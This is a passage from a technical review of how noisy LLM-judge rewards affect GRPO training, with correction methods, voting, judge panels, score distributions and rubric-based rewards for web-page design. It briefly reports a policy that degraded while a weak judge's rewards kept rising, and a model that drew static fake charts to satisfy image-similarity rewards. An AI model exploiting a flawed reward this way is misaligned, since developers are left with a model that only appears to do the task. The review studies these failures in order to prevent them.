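The formulas can be used to convert roughly between the two kinds of reward. If half the rollouts in a group are correct and a checker reverses a share p of its results at random, the correlation between observed and true advantages is 1 − 2p. With a quality spread of 4 points, judge noise of 2 points is then equivalent to reversing about 5% of results, and noise of 6 points to reversing about 22%. The experiments that corrupted individual rollouts cover this range, and they suggest that a judge with noise of 6 points can still improve a model, though noticeably less than a judge without noise would.

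Convergence also lowers the reliability of pass/fail rewards. With 10% of results reversed, reliability falls from 0.64 when half the rollouts are correct to 0.25 when 95% are.

An error in a design score should do less harm than a reversed result from a program checker. A reversed result can give the worst program in a group the same reward as the best, whereas judge noise mostly swaps pages of similar quality, and encouraging the slightly worse of two similar pages does little harm. However, once a model solves a problem every time, an accurate checker gives all its rollouts the same reward and the updates stop. A judge with a 100-point scale will almost never give 16 pages the same score, so training continues on noise.

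The bigger problem is that a model judge's errors aren't random reversals. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program that ran the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704. The model being trained reached that score early and then got worse, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges ran at temperature zero, so randomness in their wording probably had little effect on these results. Each result comes from a single run.

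*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. For all four models, training with rewards from an LLM judge gave worse average results than training with rewards from a rule-based checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 29.6% with the judge and 41.1% with the rule-based checker. With the judge, Llama 3.2 3B fell to 8.7% from 12.6% before training.

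None of these experiments used rewards for visual quality. Zhu and Kang leave open-ended tasks to future work, and Rad and colleagues do the same for creative writing scored by LLM judges. A fairly simple way to test the effect of noise on visual design would be to train several copies of a page generator with the same judge, add a different amount of random noise to each copy's scores (0, 2, 4 or 6 points), and ask people to compare the resulting pages. Any difference would come from the noise, since all the copies would share the judge's bias.

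### Changes to the optimiser

**Leaving out the division** is the simplest response to amplified noise. Dr. GRPO (for "Done Right"), a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. The four equally good bakery pages would then get advantages of +2, −1, +1 and −2, while the original group would get +7, +1, −1 and −7. The group with real differences would therefore have a much larger effect on the update.

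The noise remains, however, and a group gets more weight when its scores vary more, whatever the reason. This makes technical failures especially harmful. When page B timed out in the earlier example and scored zero, dividing by the standard deviation limited its advantage to −1.71. Without that division, the four advantages are +25, −53, +17 and +11, and this one group could outweigh several normal ones. Dr. GRPO therefore needs a judge whose noise is about the same for every prompt and a pipeline that doesn't record crashes as zeros.

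There is little evidence that Dr. GRPO helps with noisy rewards. Zhu and Kang tried it with half the reference answers wrong and found no consistent benefit over GRPO, but those errors were a form of bias, which Dr. GRPO isn't meant to fix. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with two off-the-shelf reward models. Without any correction, Dr. GRPO reached 72.6% with one and 70.9% with the other, compared with 76.5% and 72.4% for ordinary GRPO.

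**Skipping groups with little spread** removes the worst cases. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. Exact ties are rare on a 100-point scale, so a developer would have to set a minimum spread based on the judge's measured noise.

With judge noise of 2 points and 16 rollouts per group, requiring each group's scores to have a standard deviation of at least 2.6 would remove 95% of the groups with no real quality differences and fewer than 1% of those with a quality spread of 4 points. With only four rollouts per group, the minimum would have to be 3.2 to remove 95% of the groups with no real differences, and it would also remove a third of those with a 4-point spread. The method assumes that the judge is about equally noisy on all prompts. Otherwise, it keeps the groups on which the judge is most erratic. It also wastes rollouts that the developer has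 already generated and scored.

**Correcting for known error rates** is possible when the reward is pass or fail. Suppose a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones. Backward correction replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

A pass becomes 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. A correct answer gets 1 on average (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14), and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is right again, but individual rewards are still unreliable.

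In ordinary GRPO, this correction has no effect, because it shifts and scales all the rewards in a group equally and the normalisation removes any such change. Both teams that propose the correction point this out and get around it differently. Cai and colleagues feed the corrected values into the update without normalising them again. El Mansouri and colleagues still subtract the mean, but then divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation, which they obtain by subtracting the variance that the errors add.

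The same idea would work for design scores, with s_e² subtracted from the observed variance. The resulting advantages would be right on average but would vary more. In a group where quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and judge noise has a standard deviation of 2, dividing by 1 instead of 2.24 raises the noise part of the advantages from 0.89 to 2.

Forward correction, also from Cai and colleagues, needs only the false negative rate. It replaces each rollout's advantage with a fixed weight, which is the false negative rate for a pass and that rate minus 1 for a fail (+0.2 and −0.8 in the example). The weights average to zero for correct answers (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) and to −0.7 for wrong ones. The model therefore learns by moving away from wrong answers, which leaves more probability for correct ones. On average, the update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards.

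Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and estimated its false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers the checker rejected. With forward correction, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 41.1% to 43.1%. Forward correction also tolerated wrong estimates of the error rate well, while backward correction got worse when the estimates were too high. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with reward models, the gains in mathematics ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points.

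Some of those gains may have causes other than noise removal. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so in Dr. GRPO their correction multiplies every advantage by the same number. This has the same effect as weakening the drift penalty and taking larger steps. It might explain why one model reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards but only 65.7% with clean rewards. Removing noise alone shouldn't produce a better result than training on clean rewards. They also tested backward correction in GRPO with the normalisation left in place, where by their own argument it changes nothing. The model scored 72.8% with the correction and 76.5% without it, so differences of 3 or 4 points between single runs may be chance.

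Zhu and Kang found no such gains from forward correction, even when they supplied the true error rate. With half the reference answers wrong, it did about as well as plain GRPO. On database queries, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected examples. The errors in their data break the method's main assumption that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Cai and colleagues got good results when the error rate also depended on the answer's format, so the method can work despite some violations. A reference answer that is always wrong is a more serious violation, because J is negative for that question.

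These corrections are hard to apply to visual design because they need a true pass or fail for each page, a sample of pages with known labels, and error rates that stay the same as the model's style changes. El Mansouri and colleagues made their labelled sample by altering the numbers in correct solutions. A developer could similarly damage good pages, as Gao and colleagues did with websites, but the resulting error rates would measure how well the judge spots damage, not how well it compares two decent pages.

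Kang and colleagues **change how the reward enters the update**. Their method, VIMPO, trains the model so that the total change in its probabilities over an answer matches the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the group's spread. A second part of the update uses only the model's own probabilities. With 25% of results reversed, VIMPO's average accuracy fell from 39.5% to 35.9%, while GRPO's fell from 37.4% to 32.2%. These figures come from one run per setting, on mathematics only, and the noisy runs were shorter than the clean ones.

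None of these changes identifies which of two pages the judge has overrated. They alter the size of the update from a group of pages, but not the order of the pages within it. Correcting that order requires more information about the pages, such as repeated scores, which can be averaged or used to drop rollouts on which the scores disagree.

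## Repeated scoring, score distributions and panels of judges

The simplest way to reduce judge noise is to score each page several times and average the results. If the calls are independent, averaging k scores divides the variance of the noise by k and its standard deviation by √k. The table applies this to a group with a quality spread of 4 points and a judge with noise of 6 points.

| Scores per page | Noise in the average | Reliability | Chance of misordering two pages that are 4 points apart |
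| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.31 | 32% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.47 | 25% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 17% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 3% |

The first few extra scores improve precision the most. The average of nine scores from this judge is as precise as one score from a judge with noise of 2 points, so using a better judge can be cheaper than calling a weak one many times. The better judge also benefits less from repeated scoring, since averaging four scores raises its reliability only from 0.80 to 0.94.

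Averaging nine scores of one saved screenshot does nothing about errors from rendering, such as a photo caught halfway through its fade.

### How many votes a verdict needs

A developer can combine repeated verdicts such as "page A is better" by taking the majority, since they can't be averaged. Yagubyan simulated majority votes with fewer verdicts by drawing from the 50 on each pair of chat answers, and checked how often they picked the same winner as all 50. A single verdict picked the same winner 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 verdicts to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

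Those averages combine questions that needed very different numbers of votes. On the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, three votes were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and did not reach 95% even with 50. The weaker a judge's preference, the more votes it takes for the majority to reflect it reliably. If a judge prefers page A in 96% of its calls, a majority of three picks A 99.5% of the time. If it prefers A in only 60% of its calls, three votes pick A 65% of the time, 11 votes 75% and 51 votes 93%.

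Many comparisons within a GRPO group would be between pages of similar quality, which take many votes to settle, although mistakes on such close pairs do little harm. Averaged scores suit these pairs better than votes because two nearly equal pages get nearly equal rewards, whereas a majority vote declares one of them the winner. Yagubyan's 95% figure measures agreement with the judge's own 50-vote verdict, so it shows how stable the verdict is, not how often it is right.

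For web pages, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *LiveEvalBench*, compared a single evaluation with the majority result of three on each criterion. Their agents build, inspect and click through sites that 11 models wrote for 100 requests. Using three evaluations lowered the average standard deviation of the scores for a request from 23.8 to 17.6 on a 90-point scale. This 26% drop is smaller than the 42% by which averaging three independent scores would cut pure noise. The noise itself fell by more than 26% if the spread also includes real differences between the sites, which repetition can't remove.

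The standard deviation relative to the average score fell further, from 0.591 to 0.395, so the average score probably rose. A likely reason is that a site loses all the points for a criterion if a single check fails. If the agent passes a deserving site on a criterion in only 80% of evaluations, a majority of three passes it in about 90%. Voting can therefore shift scores towards the judge's usual verdict as well as steady them. The clicking agent's majority verdicts matched those of three human annotators in 85.7% of cases, but the comparison didn't include single evaluations, so it doesn't show that repetition made the agent more accurate.

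### Errors that repeated votes share

Repeating a check doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake each time. In one failure in *LiveEvalBench*, an agent had to check whether a button changes when the pointer moves over it. The agent moved the pointer there before recording how the button normally looked, so it had nothing to compare with. It tried again in the same way and then marked the button as failing.

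Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how often votes from one judge share such errors. They sampled each judge several times at temperature 0.7 on pairs of answers with a known better one, and took the majority. Their model of the result uses the judge's accuracy on a single vote, p, and the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same pair, ρ. Each pair has its own chance, q, that a vote on it is correct, and q varies between pairs according to a beta distribution:

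q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

If ρ is close to 0, every pair has about the same chance, p, of a correct vote. If ρ is close to 1, the judge is nearly always right on some pairs and nearly always wrong on the others. A jury's accuracy is the chance that most of its votes on a pair are correct, averaged over the pairs.

Suppose a judge is right on 70% of single votes and the correlation between its errors, ρ, is 0.7. If the errors were independent, a majority of three votes would be right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. With the correlation, a majority of three is right 70.4% of the time, and adding more votes can raise this only to 70.8%. That is the share of pairs on which the judge is right more than half the time. On the other pairs, adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely.

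Yang and colleagues measured correlations about this high or higher on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. They ranged from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and from 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The corrected model typically predicted the observed accuracy to within a percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier gained 1 to 2.5 points from three runs, which is also much less than independent voting would give.

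None of this contradicts the table at the start of the section, which covers only noise. The errors that votes share are bias.

### Panels of different models

Judges from different companies might make different mistakes, in which case a panel could cancel some of the bias that repetition leaves. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human labels set the correct answer. A standard formula converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

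effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Two other studies allow a rough comparison. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the effective size of a ten-judge panel. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports the error correlations for six small open models that rated text. The last two rows are calculated from these correlations using the formula.

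| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | About 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, all six models | 6 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, selected three | 3 | 0.71 | 1.2 |

The panels in the table can't be ranked against each other because their tasks and error measures differ, but in each case most of the judges added little. In the last study, three selected judges did as well as all six. All these panels judged text, and judges that rate screenshots may share more or fewer errors.

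Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli concludes that larger panels can't replace independent judges, which is fair, but the comparison favors the single judge because the best one was chosen after the results were in. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel would beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. A developer with human labels for a sample of pages should use them to find the best judge. Without labels, a small panel is a reasonable precaution.

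A cheaper panel uses one model with several wordings of the prompt. The data company Scale found that its evaluation results could change by 10% to 15% from day to day, and that combining three judges with reworded prompts cut the variance by at least half. Three independent judges would cut it by two-thirds. Rewording could also average out part of the bias that comes from a particular prompt, but Scale measured only stability. In *JudgeMoE*, adding reworded copies of the same models reduced agreement with people.

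In GRPO, a missing reply from one judge can distort the comparison between pages. Suppose three judges differ in strictness and would give equally good pages scores of 80, 70 and 60. If all three reply, every page averages 70, so the differences in strictness don't affect the comparison. But if the most lenient judge fails to reply for one page, that page averages 65 and looks worse than the others. Subtracting each judge's own group mean before averaging prevents this.

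Some software records a zero when it can't read a judge's reply, as *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes. The smallest of the paper's 13 judges gave unreadable replies to 33% of the multilingual prompts in one dataset. If the panel's scores for the bakery page are 72, 70 and 0, the mean is about 47 but the median is 70. *RoPoLL* recommends the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single overall score, this is the ordinary median.

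When none of the scores is faulty, the median is less precise than the mean. If each score has independent noise of 6 points, the mean of three scores has noise of 3.5 points and the median 4.0. If the judges differ greatly in strictness, the median is always the middle judge's score unless the developer first corrects for those differences. Software can detect and retry unreadable replies, so the median is more useful against failures that look like ordinary scores, such as a judge that suddenly rates everything near the maximum.

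### Reading the whole score distribution

Sampling a judge many times estimates an average that may be available from a single call. Just before the judge writes its grade, its next-token probabilities include one for each grade. A developer who can read them can calculate

expected score = sum of (grade × probability of that grade)

The expected score for page X in the earlier example is 3.70. If the judge answers with a grade straight away, the average of repeated scores would approach 3.70 as the number of samples grows.

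*TrustJudge* (2025) points out that keeping only the most likely grade discards much of the information in the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one page a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and another page a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 3. The most likely grade is 4 for both pages, but their expected scores are 4.45 and 3.55.

G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring text with GPT-4, already used expected scores, but its creators didn't compare them with the most likely grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) made that comparison with four judges and two benchmarks, and found the expected score more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows how often three of the judges identified the better of two answers on RewardBench, one of the two benchmarks, when they graded each answer separately from 1 to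 9. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Reasoning first, most likely grade | Reasoning first, expected score | No reasoning, most likely grade | No reasoning, expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, the most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. The expected score picked the better answer on about 70% of those tied pairs, and the two methods were about equally accurate on the other pairs. In Liu and colleagues' *JudgeMoE*, which used newer models and scales from 1–3 up to 1–100, expected scores also usually agreed better with human ratings than the most likely grades did.

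GRPO therefore wastes fewer rollouts on tied groups, but when the pages are equally good, ties no longer stop noise in the scores from affecting training.

The method is less useful when the judge reasons before it grades, because the written analysis has largely settled the grade before the probabilities are read. Suppose a judge calls the bakery page "clean" in half of its analyses and "sparse" in the other half. After "clean" it gives a 4 with a probability of 90% and otherwise a 3, and after "sparse" the probabilities are reversed. The expected score is then either 3.9 or 3.1, depending on one word. Its standard deviation across analyses is 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 for a sampled grade. Reducing it further requires averaging over several analyses.

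Wang and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. Judging without reasoning is therefore worth testing for design, but the result may not carry over. The judges in the study were text models from 2024, and a judge that has to check a long page against a detailed brief may need to reason first.

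Many developers can't see the probabilities, because some providers never expose them and others withdraw them. Long scales are also difficult, because a score such as 72 may take more than one token. A developer without access to the probabilities can still estimate the expected score by averaging sampled grades.

### RaRE: weighting confident judges and dropping disputed rollouts

The work described so far concerns evaluation, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used score distributions and a panel of judges to compute the reward in GRPO. In their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), two judges read the same answer and rubric, and each gives one rating from 1 to 5 without an explanation.

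The software reads each judge's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 and rescales them so that they add up to 1. It then computes the expected rating, E, and the variance of the distribution.

**Confidence weights.** Each judge gets a weight that falls as its distribution spreads out:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

reward = (1/5) × sum of (confidence × E) / sum of confidences

Suppose judge 1 gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance 0.09 and its confidence 0.92. Judge 2 gives 50% each to a 2 and a 4, so its expected rating is 3.0, its variance 1 and its confidence 0.5. The average weighted by confidence is 3.71 and the reward 0.74, compared with 3.55 and 0.71 for a plain average.

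**Disputed rollouts.** The software measures how far apart the judges are:

disagreement = (highest rating − lowest rating) / 4

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the rollout's reward becomes the mean reward of the undisputed rollouts in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so it doesn't affect the update. In the example, the disagreement is 1.1 / 4, or 0.275, just below the 0.30 threshold the researchers used for medicine.

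They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with eight rollouts per prompt and tested it on medical questions from HealthBench, where GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with disputed rollouts dropped | 0.347 |
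| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights with disputed rollouts dropped | 0.364 |

The plain average did worse than the better of its two judges, and dropping disputed rollouts improved the results for both pairs. The best result was 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. It isn't directly comparable with the plain average of 0.307, because the confidence weights required a different pair of judges, as Gemini doesn't expose its probabilities.

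GPT-4o-mini served as both a training judge and the grader, which could have favoured RaRE. When a model from another family regraded the answers, RaRE still came first, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single judge. Judge calls cost $4.46 per training run with RaRE. Using the larger GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and gave a HealthBench score of 0.335.

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. In a test of different thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek, on a smaller set of questions, training without a threshold scored 0.314. Dropping 2% of the rollouts gave 0.273, dropping 5% gave 0.330, and dropping 9% gave 0.301. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause of this pattern than the thresholds, since it is hard to see why dropping 2% should hurt so much and dropping 5% should help. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench don't include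 those differences, only the variation from the choice of questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RaRE averaged 0.412 over five training runs and the best single judge averaged 0.406 over five, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

In additional runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, Liu and colleagues found that the judges' disagreements were mostly systematic rather than random, with GPT-4o-mini giving the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped rollouts. One answer said that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be overridden, although the rubric required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Confidence weighting would help little here, because a judge with an expected rating of 4.99 must be almost certain of its rating. Dropping the rollout stops the model from learning from the wrong rating, but it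 also discards DeepSeek's correct low rating.

RaRE's tests covered medicine and science, not design. The same thing could happen with a bakery page if only one judge notices that a photo hides the order button. A developer who tries the method on web pages should first remove any constant difference in strictness between judges, or the filter may mostly detect which judge is more lenient. Having people look at a sample of the dropped pages would also be worthwhile.

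### More scores or more rollouts

Every extra score uses money or time that could go to another rollout. As a rough guide, the information in an update grows with the number of rollouts times the reliability of their rewards. If generating and rendering a page took no money or time, it would always be better to score k times as many pages once each than to score the same pages k times, because new pages average out the judge's noise and also add evidence about what works.

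Pages do cost something, however. If a rollout costs c_r and a judge call c_j, the number of scores per page that gives the most information for a fixed budget is

best k = (s_e / s_q) × √(c_r / c_j)

where s_e is the judge's noise and s_q the quality spread. The next table assumes that a page costs as much as four judge calls and that the budget equals 140 calls. The last two columns multiply the number of pages by the reliability, which gives the equivalent number of pages scored without noise.

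| Scores per page | Pages | Equivalent pages, noise of 6 points | Equivalent pages, noise of 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28 | 8.6 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 11.4 | 18.5 |
| 9 | About 11 | 8.6 | 10.5 |

On a fixed budget, scoring each page three times with the noisy judge provides about a third more information than scoring it once. Scoring each page nine times is no better than scoring it once, because it leaves money for far fewer pages. With the steadier judge, one score per page is best. If each page cost only as much as one judge call, the formula would give an optimum of 1.5 scores per page for the noisy judge.

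The balance therefore depends on which model costs more to run. AesCoder used GPT-5 to judge pages from a 4-billion-parameter model, so a judge call may well have cost more than generating a page. Repeated scoring makes more sense when a large model writes long, multi-page sites and a small judge scores them. It also becomes more useful if the pages grow more alike during training, since s_q then falls.

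No published experiment seems to have spent the same budget both ways. The formula treats all rollouts as equally useful, which may overstate the value of large groups. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), ordinary GRPO with 8, 12 and 16 rollouts per prompt reached final accuracies of 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% on programming problems. A developer could instead spend the money on new prompts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the average number of rollouts fixed but assigns more of them to the groups of prompts where they improve the update most.

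When training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, scoring each page several times strengthens the reward relative to the penalty, while adding rollouts does not. With noise of 6 points, a page whose true advantage is +1 gets +0.55 on average with one score per page, however many rollouts there are, and +0.80 with four. A weaker penalty would have a similar effect without extra judge calls, but it would also let the model drift further towards whatever the judge wrongly scores highly.

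## Splitting the judgement into program checks and yes/no questions

Averaging and panels give a steadier answer to a broad question such as "how good is this page, from 1 to 10?". A developer can also replace that question by having programs score whatever they can measure and having the judge answer a list of narrow yes/no questions about the rendered page. The share of answers that pass becomes the visual part of the reward.

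### One poster, five questions

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AesCode*, train models to write posters, slides and dashboards as web code, and they print the complete question list for one poster. It answers common questions from patients of a Chinese mental-health clinic. It has six question-and-answer cards, a strip of contact details, and a footer with an emergency warning beside a QR code. A holistic criterion might be that the layout is clear and well organised. Five of the poster's 14 questions break that down:

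| Question, in shortened form | Answer that passes |
| --- | --- |
| Do the six cards form three columns and two rows? | Yes |
| Is each card fully visible inside its border? | Yes |
| Is the warning to the left of the QR code? | Yes |
| Are there more than six cards? | No |
| Are the main elements free of accidental overlap? | Yes |

A judge that rates the layout as a whole has to weigh a clipped card against a misplaced QR code, and the weighting may change from one call to the next. With the list, each question is worth one fourteenth of the score, about 7 points out of 100, so the judge only has to detect the faults.

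The pass rate is also an average of 14 answers, and averaging reduces noise here for the same reason as with repeated scores. If the answers to n questions have an average variance of v, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

noise in the pass rate = √(v × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

Suppose the judge passes the poster on each question in 90% of calls. A single answer, scored 0 or 100, then has a standard deviation of 30 points. The pass rate over 14 questions has a standard deviation of 8 points if the errors are independent, and 15 points if the correlation between them is 0.2.

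Some of the judge's errors in AesCode are probably correlated, because it answers all 14 questions in one call. If it misreads the card grid, it may get the questions about arrangement, clipping and extra cards all wrong. Asking each question separately should make the errors more independent, but it takes 14 calls instead of one.

### Steady answers and correct answers

Judges seem to answer narrow questions much more consistently than in that example, at least for text. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a judge applied a rubric ten times to each of ten mathematics solutions. Repeated answers to the same rubric item agreed 98.3% of the time. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) collected three verdicts on each criterion for medical, scientific and other written answers. On average, 1.27% of the verdicts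 differed from the majority, so two verdicts on the same criterion would agree about 97.5% of the time.

At those rates, a pass rate over 14 questions would have noise of 2.5 to 3 points if the errors were independent, and about 5 to 6 points if they had a correlation of 0.2. That is clearly less than the noise in a whole-number grade from 0 to 5, which can be half a grade, or 10 points out of 100, for a borderline page. But it is no better than the 2 points of the PixelBench judge, which gave holistic scores from 0 to 100. Splitting the question therefore looks most useful for reducing noise when the alternative is a coarse grade or an erratic judge. Nobody has compared the two formats by repeatedly scoring the same web pages.

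The judge's answers are more consistent than accurate. Two researchers on Xie's team checked 664 rubric items by hand and agreed with the judge on 89.3% of them. If most of the disagreements came from random slips by the judge, its answers would differ far more often between repeats, so it must make many of the same disputed decisions each time. In AesCode, the majority of three people also agreed with the training judge on 89.3% of 150 sampled questions. At that rate, a typical list of 14 questions has about one and a half disputed answers.

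A middle grade such as "partly satisfied" adds another boundary for raters to disagree about. In *WebUIProof*, a benchmark by Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), an agent tests web interfaces and reports full, partial or no completion. They compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 samples for each of three models. In 38 of the 47 disagreements, one side said "partial" and the other said full or no completion. The other 9 were between full and no completion. Removing the middle grade would remove one of the two boundaries, but the judge would then have to pass or fail every half-working page.

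### The design graph

AesCode writes its questions from a description of what the page should contain and how it might look. The description starts from a written prompt and a reference image that an image generator makes from that prompt. The image suggests a layout and a style, but it may contain misspelled words or wrong numbers, so the reward can't simply measure how closely a page copies it.

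GPT-5.5 reads the prompt and the image and turns them into a design graph. The nodes are elements such as text blocks, charts, cards and icons, with attributes such as position and colour. The edges are relations between these elements, such as "contains", "left of", "aligned with" or "next step in the timeline". Three or more identical elements become one node with a count, so the six clinic cards don't produce six nearly identical questions.

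In a second call, GPT-5.5 writes 10 to 20 questions (14.1 on average), each tied to a node, a relation, a group of nodes or the whole page. It isn't allowed to ask what a text says, because a program checks that. It also isn't allowed to ask what a picture shows, because another valid page could have a different picture in the same place. The judge, also GPT-5.5, later sees only the rendered page and the questions. It can answer "unclear", which doesn't count as a pass.

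Six programs supply the other rewards:

| Check | How the program calculates the score |
| --- | --- |
| Execution | 0 for a page that doesn't render, 0.67 for one uncaught script error, 0.45 for two |
| Text | Share of the required phrases present, reduced if text overlaps or leaves the canvas |
| Boundary | How much of any overflowing element is still on the canvas, averaged with how well the page's proportions match |
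| Tables and charts | Share of expected table rows reproduced, or 60% for a chart's data and 40% for its type |
| Layout | How close each text block is to the matching block in the reference image |
| Whitespace | How similar the pattern of filled and empty areas is to that of the reference image |

The layout and whitespace checks still reward similarity to a reference, but they are more tolerant than a pixel comparison. Neither compares colours or typefaces, and a text block that is off by 15% of the canvas still gets 0.61 for its position. AesCode also records a judge timeout as a technical failure instead of giving the design a zero.

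The program checks matter most for things that an image can fake. The benchmark for AesCode has 89 prompts that require a table or a chart, and the charts have to be live objects with readable data. The 8-billion-parameter model produced a live chart on 73 of these prompts before training and on 80 after training with AesCode's rewards. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to reproduce reference images, but it learned to draw static imitations of charts and produced live ones on only 15 prompts. Further training of this fine-tuned model with a VLM judge's overall score raised the number to 26, while further training with image similarity lowered it to 8.

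### Normalising each reward separately

Seven rewards have to become one advantage for each page. Adding them up and applying GRPO to the total lets whichever reward varies most dominate the result. AesCode instead uses group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, or GDPO, which applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward separately and then averages the results:

final advantage = (advantage on reward 1 + … + advantage on reward n) / n

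where n is the number of rewards that apply to the page.

Suppose four bakery pages have only two rewards, one for required text and one for the question list.

| Page | Text score | Questions passed | Advantage if rewards are summed first | Advantage with separate normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 10 of 14 | +0.76 | −0.21 |
| B | 0.6 | 12 of 14 | −0.76 | +0.21 |
| C | 1.0 | 11 of 14 | +1.19 | +0.50 |
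| D | 0.6 | 11 of 14 | −1.19 | −0.50 |

When the rewards are summed before normalisation, the text score determines the sign of every advantage because it varies more. When they are normalised separately, page B's better design outweighs its missing text. That might be the wrong result for a bakery, because customers need to see its opening hours.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for tasks such as tool use, mathematics and programming. Its version adds the separate advantages and then normalises again across the whole training batch. Its simplest example has two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards, and one rollout earns neither. GRPO gives the other rollout an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both, before the final normalisation. On AIME competition problems, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than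 GRPO's for one model and up to 2.3% higher for another. *APE* (2026), a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, makes the same switch when a VLM judge scores several test points separately.

Liu's team also found that if one reward is much easier to raise than another, the model may optimize the easy one almost regardless of how the two are weighted. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked more reliably than changing the weights. For the bakery, a page could earn credit for its looks only if its text score reached 0.9.

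Normalising each reward separately is a problem when the judge is noisy, because a reward with tiny differences gets as much influence as one with large differences. GRPO then magnifies the noise in each reward. Suppose eight pages are equally good and the judge wrongly fails one of them on one question. That page gets an advantage of −2.65 on the question list. Averaging over seven rewards reduces the effect to −0.38, so the program checks dilute the judge's mistakes and correct answers equally.

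### What the ablation shows about noise

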